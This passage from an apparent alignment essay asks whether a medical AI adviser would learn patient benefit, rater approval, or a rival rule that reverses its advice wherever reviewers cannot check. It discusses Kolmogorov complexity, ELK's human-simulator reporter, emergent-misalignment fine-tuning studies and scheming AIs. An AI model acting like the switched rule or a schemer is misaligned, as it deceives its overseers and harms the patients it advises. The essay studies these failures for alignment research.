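Limiting how hard an adviser searches reduces the harm a wrong value function can do, but it doesn't make the adviser more likely to learn the right one. A common suggestion for learning the right one is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest function that fits the verified judgments. Function G, which reverses B's ranking wherever no one can check, looks more complicated than B. To compare them precisely, we can again use Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function.

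### What a switch costs

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the measure with two strings of a million binary digits. If every digit is 1, "one million ones" describes the string completely, so its complexity is low. If the digits came from coin tosses, the shortest description would probably be about a million bits long. The complexity of a value function is the length of the shortest program that takes any case and returns the function's verdict on it.

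If every extra bit again halves the prior, each function gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. In rough outline, the programs for B and G are:

- B: return the benefit to the patient.
- G: if reviewers could check this case, return the benefit to the patient; otherwise return minus the benefit.

Suppose the switch in G takes 20 bits. B then starts with 2²⁰ times the weight of G, or odds of about a million to 1, and verified judgments leave those odds unchanged. Twenty bits may be a low estimate. A switch that depends on a date can be short, but this one has to compute what a team of reviewers could establish about any medical case. That could take thousands of bits, unless the learner already has a model of reviewers that it can reuse.

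The prior favors B less strongly over all the patched rivals combined than over any one of them. Twenty binary digits can encode 1,048,576 different patches. If all of them were valid and fitted the verified judgments, their combined prior weight would equal B's. They wouldn't all reverse the same verdicts, though, and a learner that picks the single shortest function would still pick B.

Christiano and colleagues set such rivals aside in their work on the guarded diamond. Their example is a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They expected ordinary regularisation, such as stopping training early, to rule it out.

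The no-free-lunch theorem also doesn't hold under a simplicity prior. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simple problems are more probable, roughly as such a prior assumes, some algorithm has an average error below 1/2 on unseen cases. They call this result extremely weak, and they doubt that even the best algorithm would do well under such a prior unless its training data covered the cases broadly.

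### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of the same data differ by at most roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. This bound is the same however long the data are, so theorists often ignore it.

We can't ignore it for B and G. Lattimore and Hutter estimate that the constants in their bounds, which are the lengths of programs for simple transformations, are around 100 to 500 bits. A difference of 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰, while a 20-bit switch changes them by a factor of about a million. Goodman's symmetry between predicates also applies to programs. In a language whose basic vocabulary includes "grood" (good if checkable, bad if not), G takes one word and B needs the switch, so the same prior would favour G by a million to one.

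In ordinary prediction, a badly chosen language does only limited damage, because later observations outweigh the constant. But every verified judgment is consistent with both B and G, so these judgments can never correct a learner whose language favours the wrong one.

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) calls this dependence on language "fatal" for using Kolmogorov complexity to choose between theories, and proposes a repair. The problem Scorzato describes is that anyone can define a symbol Ξ so that an entire theory becomes "Ξ = 0", which is as short as a theory can be. Scorzato argues that this version isn't equivalent to the original, because nobody can measure Ξ directly. A direct measurement gives a value with a single unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer can show 20 ± 1 °C, but one reading can't mean "either 20 ± 1 or 30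 ± 1". Scorzato counts two formulations of a theory as equivalent only if they have the same logical consequences and let people measure the same things with the same precision. A theory's complexity is then the length of its shortest equivalent formulation in any language.

"Grue" does badly by this standard. Suppose a gemologist examines a green emerald very close to time t, with a clock that might be slightly wrong. The possible results form one small range in terms of colour and time, but two separate pieces in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if it was examined before t and bleen if it was examined after. A theory about grue therefore has to define grue using colour and time, which makes the theory longer. "Grood" has a similar problem. A reviewer who is sure that a reply is good, but unsure whether the case counts as checkable, would have to report that the reply is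 either grood or bood, with nothing in between.

This is a real asymmetry between B and G, but Scorzato's aim is to describe which theories scientists accept. He rejects the demand to show that those theories are more likely to succeed in future, since he regards that as Hume's problem of induction, which nobody can be expected to solve. The company, however, needs good advice in future cases, and training a neural network need not select functions the way scientists choose theories. The standard also does not count against function A, which ranks replies by how strongly raters would approve of them, because a rater's choice between two replies is about as direct as a measurement can be, while a patient's long-term benefit has to be inferred from many other measurements.

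### When the rival has no switch

A program that computes A has to predict what raters think of medical advice, including their mistakes, while one that computes B has to predict what the advice will do to patients and needs some account of which outcomes are better. Since A isn't B with something added, there is no obvious reason for A's program to be longer. It is hard to guess which would be shorter for a learner that started from nothing.

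For a large language model, the relevant measure is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program for a function given everything the model has already learned. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can probably already predict how people would react to a piece of advice, so learning A might take only the few bits needed to connect that prediction to the score. Learning B might be just as easy if the model already has a concept that matches "benefits the patient". But if A needs 10 bits fewer than B, its prior probability is 1,024 times as high.

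Christiano and colleagues studied this difficulty in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting a system to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that people can't see. They compare the direct translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out, with the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. For this comparison, they imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's variables could include whether the diamond is in the room and the voltage on a particular wire. The person's net has different variables.

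In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the human simulator translates only the observations from the predictor's net into the person's, then works out everything else as the person would. The direct translator must also identify which of the predictor's variables amount to "the diamond is in the room". That translation is short if the predictor has one variable for exactly that, but it could be long if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, and could get longer as predictors become more sophisticated. The human simulator avoids this growth because the person's net stays the same size. So a preference for short programs could favour the human simulator most strongly when the predictor models the most things we don't understand.

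This argument is about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so they counted any plausible predictor that defeats a method as a counterexample, regardless of how likely it was. They also thought it plausible, at first sight, that a network would most naturally answer by direct translation. They considered several ways to penalise the human simulator and argued that none was enough.

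Later proposals to separate the two reporters relied on something other than length. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because only the direct translator's answers distinguish the real diamond from a convincing fake. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to vary its answers.

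Another proposal, *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, makes the predictor forecast the video from the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out what people can't see, so the forecasts would get worse whenever that information mattered. The proposal assumes that direct translation preserves everything in the predictor's model, a strong assumption if the predictor has concepts that people lack. A reporter might also use its answers to uncheckable questions as a private code for information that improves the forecast. A medical version could require the adviser to forecast test results from its own statements about how a patient is doing. That would discourage reassuring statements that leave out information relevant to the forecast, but only for outcomes that someone eventually records.

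### What neural networks find simple

Experiments can test whether a real network prefers short programs. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) generated number sequences with formulas built from the number 2, the position i in the sequence, and three arithmetic operations. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured each sequence's complexity by its shortest formula and compared it with the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models assigned to the sequence. The probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, which is not far from the 2⁻ᴷ prior. The largest GPT-3 model gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

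This preference is an inductive bias that comes partly from a network's design and partly from its training data. Goldblum and colleagues also generated strings with GPT-2 networks whose weights were still random, and these networks already favoured repetitive strings. Trained versions favoured them more strongly.

These models are old, and number sequences are very different from medical ethics. The experiments make it less likely that a network would learn an arbitrary patch, but we can't infer from a short formula for a sequence whether benefit or approval is simpler for a network. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. This limit prevents them from running many short programs that would generalise well, and on some problems they learn shortcuts that generalise badly. Preferring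 the reply that looks thorough takes far less computation than working out what a drug combination will do over thirty years.

### How far a harmful lesson spreads

More recent experiments test something closer to values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained them further on a small, chosen set of examples. In these examples, programming requests were answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. Afterwards the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as *emergent misalignment*.

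Training data of this kind fit at least two functions. The narrow one is harmful in this domain and behaves as before elsewhere, while the general one is harmful everywhere. Only the narrow function has to switch behavior depending on the domain, so these experiments show something about how readily a network learns such a switch.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four domains. They then asked it 24 general questions and 30 new questions from its training domain. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and clearly harmful. In a second version, they added ordinary requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the harmful data. They chose good answers to which an aligned model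 assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from a single run in each case.

| Training domain | General questions | Same domain | General questions, safe examples added | Same domain, safe examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 51.6% | 0.3% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 22.7% | 0.8% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 51.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% |
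| Security advice | 26.3% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 18.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of the general questions. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, the rate was zero, so the rise to 19.8% came from the harmful content and not just from further training. With about 270 safe examples, the model learned something close to the narrow function. It could represent the switch, but it didn't fully learn it without those examples.

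Changing how the model trains, while keeping the data the same, has been less successful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They found no run that fitted the harmful data at least as well as another but behaved much better on other questions. However, they tested only one model and one dataset, and all their runs may have reached much the same solution. Kaczér and colleagues did reduce the rate of misaligned answers to general questions to 1.6% for a model trained on medical advice, by penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour, but its rate on medical questions also fell, from 51.7% to 35.8%.

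For the medical adviser, this is encouraging about G, because networks seem unlikely to learn a switch that the training data don't require. It is less encouraging about everything else, because the function with no switch was the one nobody wanted. Kaczér and colleagues could correct the model because they had good answers to questions outside the harmful domain. To do the same, the company would need correct labels for cases no one can check.

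The models did not learn to be harmful everywhere either, since most of their answers to general questions were not misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote the training data in another format, for instance by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The language model that scored the answers agreed only moderately with human scores (a correlation of 0.60), but it is hard to explain why changing the format would halve misalignment if the models had simply learned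 to be harmful.

So a network's own representation seems to largely determine which functions count as simple, as the programming language does in the theory. The network may represent two cases very differently even if they look alike to a physician. What the network learned earlier matters too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which uses small artificial tasks, misalignment learned on a hard task spread further when the model had seen more of the misaligned behaviour in its original training. The ratio of misalignment outside the task to misalignment on it rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

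There may also be no single general function for networks to find. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

### Switches that the data support

Networks do learn to switch their behavior on a condition when the training data include cases both with and without it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, although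 neither question is about recipes.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation had a stronger effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, and less than 0.4% of the time when it didn't.

A switch shortens the total description if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the function. The fish recipes gave the model a reason to learn a switch, but verified judgments give a learner no reason to learn G, because they contain no uncheckable cases. Suppose, though, that the company also trains on raters' opinions about cases like the rare disease. By the earlier calculation, each patterned error that a rival predicts counts against B by about 6.64 bits, so four such errors would outweigh a 20-bit switch from benefit to approval. A learner might also learn A, which needs no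 switch.

The features that a network learns can be much cruder than approval. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples is enough to suppress broad misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw something similar when a misaligned model recovered after only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model may have been learning partly from the length of the answers, which nobody had intended.

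### Counting goals and weighing them

Some researchers have argued that training may produce an unintended function because there are so many of them. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. The strict argument is that very many goals would give an AI this reason to behave well, while only fairly specific goals would make it behave well for the intended reasons. High-reward schemers would therefore outnumber high-reward AIs with the intended motives, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser argument that, because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training would avoid it.

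In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 of these problems, a network could in principle answer the rest in about 10^430,096,561 ways, nearly all of them mostly wrong. But networks trained on those 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

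Networks can represent the bad continuations. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else, and found such networks close to the ones that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training still produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new cases. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument is mistaken in giving every possibility equal probability.

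They are right about that, and the point also applies to the 2ⁿ extensions that fit the company's verified judgments. But the bad continuations in the addition example are nearly all arbitrary lists of wrong answers, so the example mainly counts against patched rivals. Medical advice has at least two obvious continuations, benefit and approval, where addition has only one, and networks' success at addition gives us no reason to expect benefit over approval or the reverse.

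Belrose and Pope also make an argument that would eliminate the difference between A and B. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how evolution could have made frogs that aim at flies rather than at small black dots, since the two nearly always occur together in the frog's world. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AI. That may be a good answer for the frog, but the adviser is likely to meet patients with rare diseases, for whom A and B recommend different treatments, and a patient who gets the worse plan is no better off if the adviser has no inner goal.

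They also doubt that simplicity can settle which goals training will produce. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling a goal simple is just calling it likely. They suggest looking instead at the biases of actual networks, such as a preference for functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Such a preference would count against both schemers and G. Dubiński and colleagues' models are a partial counterexample, since changing "road" to "fishing" was enough to alter their behaviour, but the models had trained on examples from both sides of the switch.

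A better version of the counting argument would weigh the rivals instead of counting them. Suppose eight natural rivals fit the verified judgments, and each takes three more bits to specify than B. Each then starts with an eighth of B's weight, so together they are as probable as B, even though B is the simplest function. If each took 20 more bits than B, their combined probability would be less than one in 100,000. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a real network, because nobody knows how many bits it needs to represent "benefits the patient" or "would satisfy a rater".

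## Whether good and bad form natural categories

The number of bits needed to specify a value function depends on which concepts the learner already has, so the appeal to simplicity leads back to a question about concepts. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists as one possible answer that "green" is a better starting point than "grue" because green things really are alike. This answer is based on a difference between the properties rather than the words for them, so Goodman's symmetrical definitions do not refute it. If goodness were a real category in this sense, a learner that followed real categories would have a reason to extend its training in the intended way.

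### An inherited sense of similarity

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine developed this answer in the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He observed that any creature that learns from experience must already treat some things as more alike than others. An animal rewarded with food for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some sense of which things are alike, the animal could learn nothing about other responses from being rewarded for one.

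Quine then asked why this inborn ordering fits the world well enough for predictions to come true. He answered, in a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that natural selection presumably produced it. Creatures that grouped berries in grue-like ways would have eaten the wrong ones. Quine also thought that people improve on the ordering as they mature, and that scientists eventually replace it with standards of similarity drawn from their theories. Whales look like fish, for example, but zoologists group them with mice.

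People now reason well about antibiotics and quarks, which our ancestors never encountered, because they revised their categories when predictions failed. So the fact that selection could not have tuned our sense of similarity to such cases doesn't by itself show that we will judge them badly. But we can't revise our categories this way for uncheckable cases, because we can't see whether our predictions about them fail. The lack of an evolutionary history therefore matters more for those cases than it does in physics.

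On the other hand, natural selection responds to consequences whether or not anyone notices them. Rotting meat disgusted people long before anyone could connect it with microbes, so an inherited reaction can be right about something nobody could verify. But selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, which is often different from what is good for them. There has been little selection pressure to judge well how a medical treatment will affect someone decades later, in their seventies, and the choice between two thirty-year treatment plans may depend on that.

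The strength of the objection also depends on what value is. Emeralds would be green whatever people found similar, so our sense of similarity could be wrong about them. But on some views in ethics, what is good for people depends partly on what they are disposed to care about. The reactions we inherited through evolution would then partly determine what is good, which leaves less room for them to be mistaken. A neural network would still have to learn those reactions from its training.

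### Natural properties as meanings

David Lewis made the idea of a real category more exact in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which holds that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that sharing them makes things genuinely alike. The perfectly natural properties are those a completed physics would mention, such as electric charge, and other properties are natural to a greater or lesser degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* points out that anyone who has seen a few pairs of properties sorted into the more and the less natural can confidently sort many others.

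Naturalness is partly a way to fix a problem with simplicity. Lewis noticed that an invented symbol can shorten any theory to almost nothing, a trick Scorzato later discussed. Lewis therefore proposed comparing theories only when their basic words refer to perfectly natural properties. He admitted that this doesn't settle how to measure simplicity, but thought the problem would be insoluble without some such restriction.

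Lewis also used naturalness to explain how words get their meanings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that reinterpreting the words of any consistent theory can make it true in countless ways, provided the world contains enough things. Lewis replied that some things are more *eligible* to be meant than others. A cat called Bruce is a good candidate for the name "Bruce", while the cat-shaped mass of air and dust a few steps behind him is a bad one, because little changes at its edges. People can mean grueness, since they discuss it, but an interpretation is worse if it gives an ordinary colour word that meaning.

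The same problem arises for wants. Lewis describes a person by two functions: C, which gives each possible world a probability, and V, which gives it a value. Suppose a donor sends money abroad and never learns what happens to it. There are two worlds in which the donor has the same evidence and acts in the same way:

| World | Ordinary interpretation: probability, value | Swapped interpretation: probability, value |
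|---|---|---|
| The money feeds children | 0.9, +10 | 0.1, −10 |
| The money harms children | 0.1, −10 | 0.9, +10 |
| Expected value of giving | 8 | 8 |

If keeping the money is worth 0, both interpretations imply that the donor will give. The second describes someone who expects to harm children and wants to. Lewis shows more generally that we can swap the probabilities and values of any two worlds that are alike in the person's evidence and behaviour without making the interpretation fit any worse. This anticipates Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs, although here the person is rational in both versions, and strange beliefs make the strange values consistent with the behaviour.

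To rule out the second interpretation, Lewis adds a presumption that people believe and want fairly natural things. By default, we should interpret someone as wanting a long life rather than a long life with an exception for people born on a Monday. A person can still want something like function G, but only if they do or think something that fits the ordinary interpretation badly. Scholars dispute how much of Lewis's theory of meaning was supposed to depend on this presumption, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues against the orthodox reading.

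If Lewis is right, the clinicians who trained the medical adviser meant something like B rather than G, even though they never thought about G. But he presents the presumption as part of what it is to want something. He explicitly denies that it is a psychological discovery or that it permits us to assume good sense in others without evidence. A company therefore can't use it to predict what its adviser will do. If the adviser is disposed to reverse its advice in uncheckable cases, that disposition counts against the friendly interpretation whether or not anyone has observed it.

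Lewis's discussion of heat gives some help with function A. When butter melts in a skillet, he wants to say that moving molecules caused it, and that "having whatever plays the role of heat" was not a second cause. The second property is less natural because many different things could play that role, and because whether something does depends on what happens elsewhere. "Being what raters approve of" has both defects, since very different replies can win approval, and whether a reply does depends on people who may be nowhere near the patient. But benefit isn't obviously much more natural, since less pain, a lower risk of stroke and another year at home are very different physically.

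### Whether "good" has an eligible meaning

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed one way such different things could form a category. He argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism maintains them, even if no single property is essential. Biological species are the standard example. In 1988 Boyd applied this account to ethics. Health, friendship and autonomy satisfy human needs, and having one usually makes it easier to have the others. Goodness could then support predictions, as species membership does.

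The reliability of a cluster depends on the mechanism that keeps its properties together. In most ordinary consultations, the treatment that extends a patient's life also reduces pain and preserves independence, so clinicians can learn "benefit" without deciding how much each of these matters. A new drug combination that added ten years of life but removed most of the patient's independence would separate these properties. Boyd's account allows for such borderline cases, but it doesn't settle what a company should want its adviser to say about them.

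Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's view in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth, one property causes people to call actions "right", perhaps producing good consequences. On Twin Earth, people use the same word to praise actions and guide their choices, but a different property causes them to use it, perhaps conformity to certain duties. If a word means whatever causes its use, the two peoples mean different things by "right" and aren't disagreeing when one calls an action right and the other denies it. To most readers, though, they seem to disagree about what is right.

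Lewis's idea of eligible meanings could explain the disagreement. In 2006, Mark van Roojen proposed that both words could refer to the same property if it was the most eligible meaning for a moral word. He suggested judging eligibility by the categories that matter to ethics rather than to physics. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended a related solution in 2016. On both accounts, moral properties act as "reference magnets", so the two communities can mean the same property even if one or both sometimes misapply the word.

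This would help in the case of the medical adviser, because raters could then be wrong by their own standard. Clinicians who call the familiar-looking plan "better" for the patient with the rare disease would still mean *more beneficial*, and they would be mistaken. B would then match what they mean by "better", even though A matches their verdict in this case. Without a magnet, someone could argue that a word clinicians always apply to familiar-looking plans means something closer to A.

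However, the proposal works only if moral properties are special in the required way, and nothing in physics suggests that they are. Van Roojen's adjustment avoids that difficulty, but it requires someone to know which categories matter to ethics before using them to fix what ethical words mean. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, openly accepts a version of this requirement. He explains why "wrong" keeps a stable meaning by combining a theory of how to interpret people with assumptions about what is actually right and wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise concluded that an observer of human behaviour must supply normative assumptions.

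### The challenge from "ought*"

Matti Eklund has asked what would follow if natural categories did not fix what some value words refer to. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, restates the problem from his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. Suppose another community has a concept, ought*, that plays the same role in its members' lives as "ought" does in ours. They use it to deliberate, act and criticise each other, but it picks out different actions. Each community knows what its own concept requires, and neither is mistaken about the facts.

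We can say that people should follow "ought", but "should" is our word, and the other community can equally say that people should* follow "ought*". Eklund borrows McPherson's phrase "alarming symmetry" for this. Calling our concept privileged doesn't break the symmetry. If "privileged" is a normative word, the other community has "privileged*". If it is a descriptive word such as "more natural", someone can accept that our concept is more natural and still ask why that should decide what to do.

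One response is that no such concept is possible because a concept's role in guiding action determines which property it refers to. Eklund doubts this, partly because leading theories of moral language also appeal to other factors, such as what causes people to use a word. Even if the response worked, another community could have a whole system of concepts that have no counterparts among ours. He also considers expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts, and argues that it offers no new solution. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson (2018) argues that tying meaning to a concept's role would not secure what these realists want, and that they can answer Eklund's main challenge without doing so.

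These realists are the ones Eklund calls "ardent", who believe that reality itself favours some actions over others. A company training a medical adviser needs only for it to use the clinicians' concept, whether or not reality favours that concept. Eklund's argument mainly threatens the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would find the right values on its own. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) illustrates the practical difficulty with someone who knows both the normative facts and their twins and still has to decide which to consult. An adviser that could tell benefit from approval would likewise still have to decide which to follow.

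### Learning an ethical word from examples

Besides the question of what value words mean, a learner that has only examples faces the question of whether the cases share anything it could detect. Philosophers have argued about this since John McDowell's essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). McDowell criticized philosophers who thought they could split a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates, such as "cruel" or "courageous", into a description and a separate attitude. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that these philosophers assumed the concept has a descriptive shape, so someone could master its use without making the evaluation.

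McDowell doubted that good and bad form natural categories. Imagine an outsider who records every act that a community calls cruel but doesn't know why its members mind cruelty. The acts may have nothing in common that the outsider could state in neutral terms. Teasing, for example, can be cruel in one friendship and affectionate in another. If so, the outsider could have a perfect record of past uses and still not know whether the word applies to the next case. Members of the community would find that case easy because they share the concern behind the word.

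Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that the pattern must be there. They begin by noting that descriptive information changes our moral verdicts. We might judge an act wrong because it broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. They then turn to how people learn the word "wrong". Nobody meets every wrong action, yet after enough examples people can apply the word to new ones. The best explanation, they argue, is that people have learned to recognize something the examples share.

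The cases can share a pattern without sharing any single feature. Wittgenstein gave "game" as an example of a word whose instances have no common feature. Chess and tennis both have opponents, tennis and bouncing a ball against a wall both use a ball, and bouncing a ball against a wall and solitaire both need only one player. None of these features covers all four, but each of the four has an opponent *or* uses a ball *or* needs only one player. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would count a complicated "or" condition of this kind as a pattern. This particular condition is too broad, because it also includes knitting, which needs only one person. A workable version would be much longer.

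Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the view that moral terms may have no shared pattern. One of Tsu's objections comes from Jay Garfield, who argued that people could learn such a pattern only if it was short and clear. Nobody has written one down even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that people follow patterns they can't state, but Tsu thinks they would need to explain how. Machine learning has since made that answer easier to believe, because networks learn to recognise faces from examples, using millions of parameters that no one can turn into a definition.

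But the reply's success creates a problem for the appeal to naturalness. "Grue" is also defined by a disjunction. If any disjunction counts as a pattern, G's verdicts have a pattern too, so finding one in good advice gives a learner no reason to prefer B. Lewis's ranking of properties would penalise G for its disjunction, but it would also penalise "good" if "good" amounts to a very long disjunction in descriptive terms. G would still rank lower because it has one more switch, but the learner would be comparing two unnatural properties rather than a natural one and a gerrymandered one.

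If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, nothing in the subject matter prevents a system trained only on examples from learning the intended function. Their argument doesn't imply that the system will learn it. The argument rests on people's ability to handle new cases *correctly*, and observers can confirm that ability only in cases they can check. People also come to the examples with similar needs and upbringings, which may be why they agree on how to extend them to new cases.

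If McDowell is right, the system has to acquire something like the clinicians' concern for patients before it can apply "better" to new cases as they would. Until then, it is an outsider, and more examples may not help. Matching verdicts would then be an especially poor sign of shared values. Language models can now often classify unfamiliar acts as cruel or kind, but this doesn't refute McDowell, since they learned from text written by people who cared whether acts were cruel.

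### Whether different learners find the same concepts

In AI research, the view closest to Lewis's is the *natural abstraction hypothesis* of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. It holds that the world makes certain summaries useful, so a wide range of learners will arrive at the same ones. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone a metre away who wants to predict its behaviour needs little more than its temperature and pressure, because the effects of almost all other details about the molecules fade with distance. If most human concepts are summaries of this kind, an AI should have them too, and developers would only need to locate them.

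Wentworth and David Lorell have proved theorems that make part of this precise. In a simplified version, two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, each determine some quantity Λ exactly, and M is any variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once it is known. Then M must also determine Λ. Once M is known, the value of Λ read from X₁ still always matches the value read from X₂, even though X₁ and X₂ are independent. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so M must fix the value of Λ. A learner that uses M to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ therefore has enough information to determine Λ, whatever other concepts it uses.

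A patient's general health comes fairly close to meeting the condition, because blood tests and the distance she can walk each give a good indication of it. G's reversed ranking doesn't, because nothing in the patient's body indicates whether a reviewer can follow the treatment. Unfortunately, the opinion of a panel of raters meets the condition rather well, because half the panel's judgments reveal what the other half will approve of. The theorem therefore implies that a capable learner has reason to have concepts of both health and approval, but it doesn't determine which of them training will connect to the score.

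The evidence for convergence is suggestive. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. For each item, they looked at which other items a model placed closest to it. The more capable the language model, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, though neither kind of model had trained on the other's data. The similarity reached only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of it may come from the people who chose what to photograph and what to write about. Agreement about which pictures are alike is also very different from agreement about values. Even if models agreed closely about values, they could all have learned the same rival rule.

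### Drawing the boundary in new cases

Robert Miles, who writes and makes videos about AI safety, has raised an objection that would hold even if every learner converged on our present concepts. In the vault example of Christiano and colleagues, the reporter answers only factual questions, and people apply their own values to the answers. Miles argues that in a strange enough situation, the concepts in those questions stop working. People then revise the concepts in ways that depend on what they care about. Factual questions and true answers leave out those values, so they can't show how people will revise the concepts.

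Until mechanical ventilators spread in the 1950s, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Every clear case of death therefore fitted both "the heart has stopped for good" and "the brain has stopped for good". Ventilators produced patients with a beating heart and no brain function. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed counting such patients as dead, partly because of the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. A learner trained on every death certificate from before 1950 could not have worked out that answer from them, because both definitions fitted all of those deaths.

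The objection affects some concepts more than others. Asking whether a drug combination makes bleeding more likely means the same thing for a very unusual patient as for a typical one. An AI could also avoid some broken concepts by describing the situation in more detail. For example, it could report that a patient on a ventilator has a beating heart but a brain that is not working, and let people decide what to call that condition. This works only if people can understand the description, as they could in the patient's case. They might not be able to understand a description of an intricate plan that plays out over thirty years.

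The concept "benefits the patient" is among the most vulnerable to the objection. When a treatment prolongs life but changes the patient's personality, or relieves suffering by dulling every other feeling, doctors can't determine whether it benefits the patient by examining more patients, because they are partly deciding which of the patient's interests should count.

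## Human usage, pretraining and stated reasons as sources of bias

Clinicians agree about most new cases without having to decide which of a patient's interests should count, much as English speakers agree on whether an unfamiliar leaf is green. Goodman attributed such agreement to people's history of making predictions with some words and not others, rather than to natural categories. Developers pass on much of that history to a language model when they train it on human writing, and they can add to it by writing out the reasons for the judgments they want the model to learn.

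### Goodman's own solution

Goodman's solution, in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, relies on the *entrenchment* of predicates. A predicate's entrenchment is how often people have used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, in past predictions. People had been making predictions about green things for thousands of years before anyone thought of "grue", so "green" is far better entrenched.

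In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the rule applies to whole hypotheses. A hypothesis is *supported* if some examined cases fit it, *unviolated* if none contradicts it, and *unexhausted* if some cases are still unexamined. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions today. When two such hypotheses conflict, the one with the better-entrenched predicates overrides the other, so we may project "green". Goodman called two conflicting hypotheses *nonprojectible* if nothing overrides either of them.

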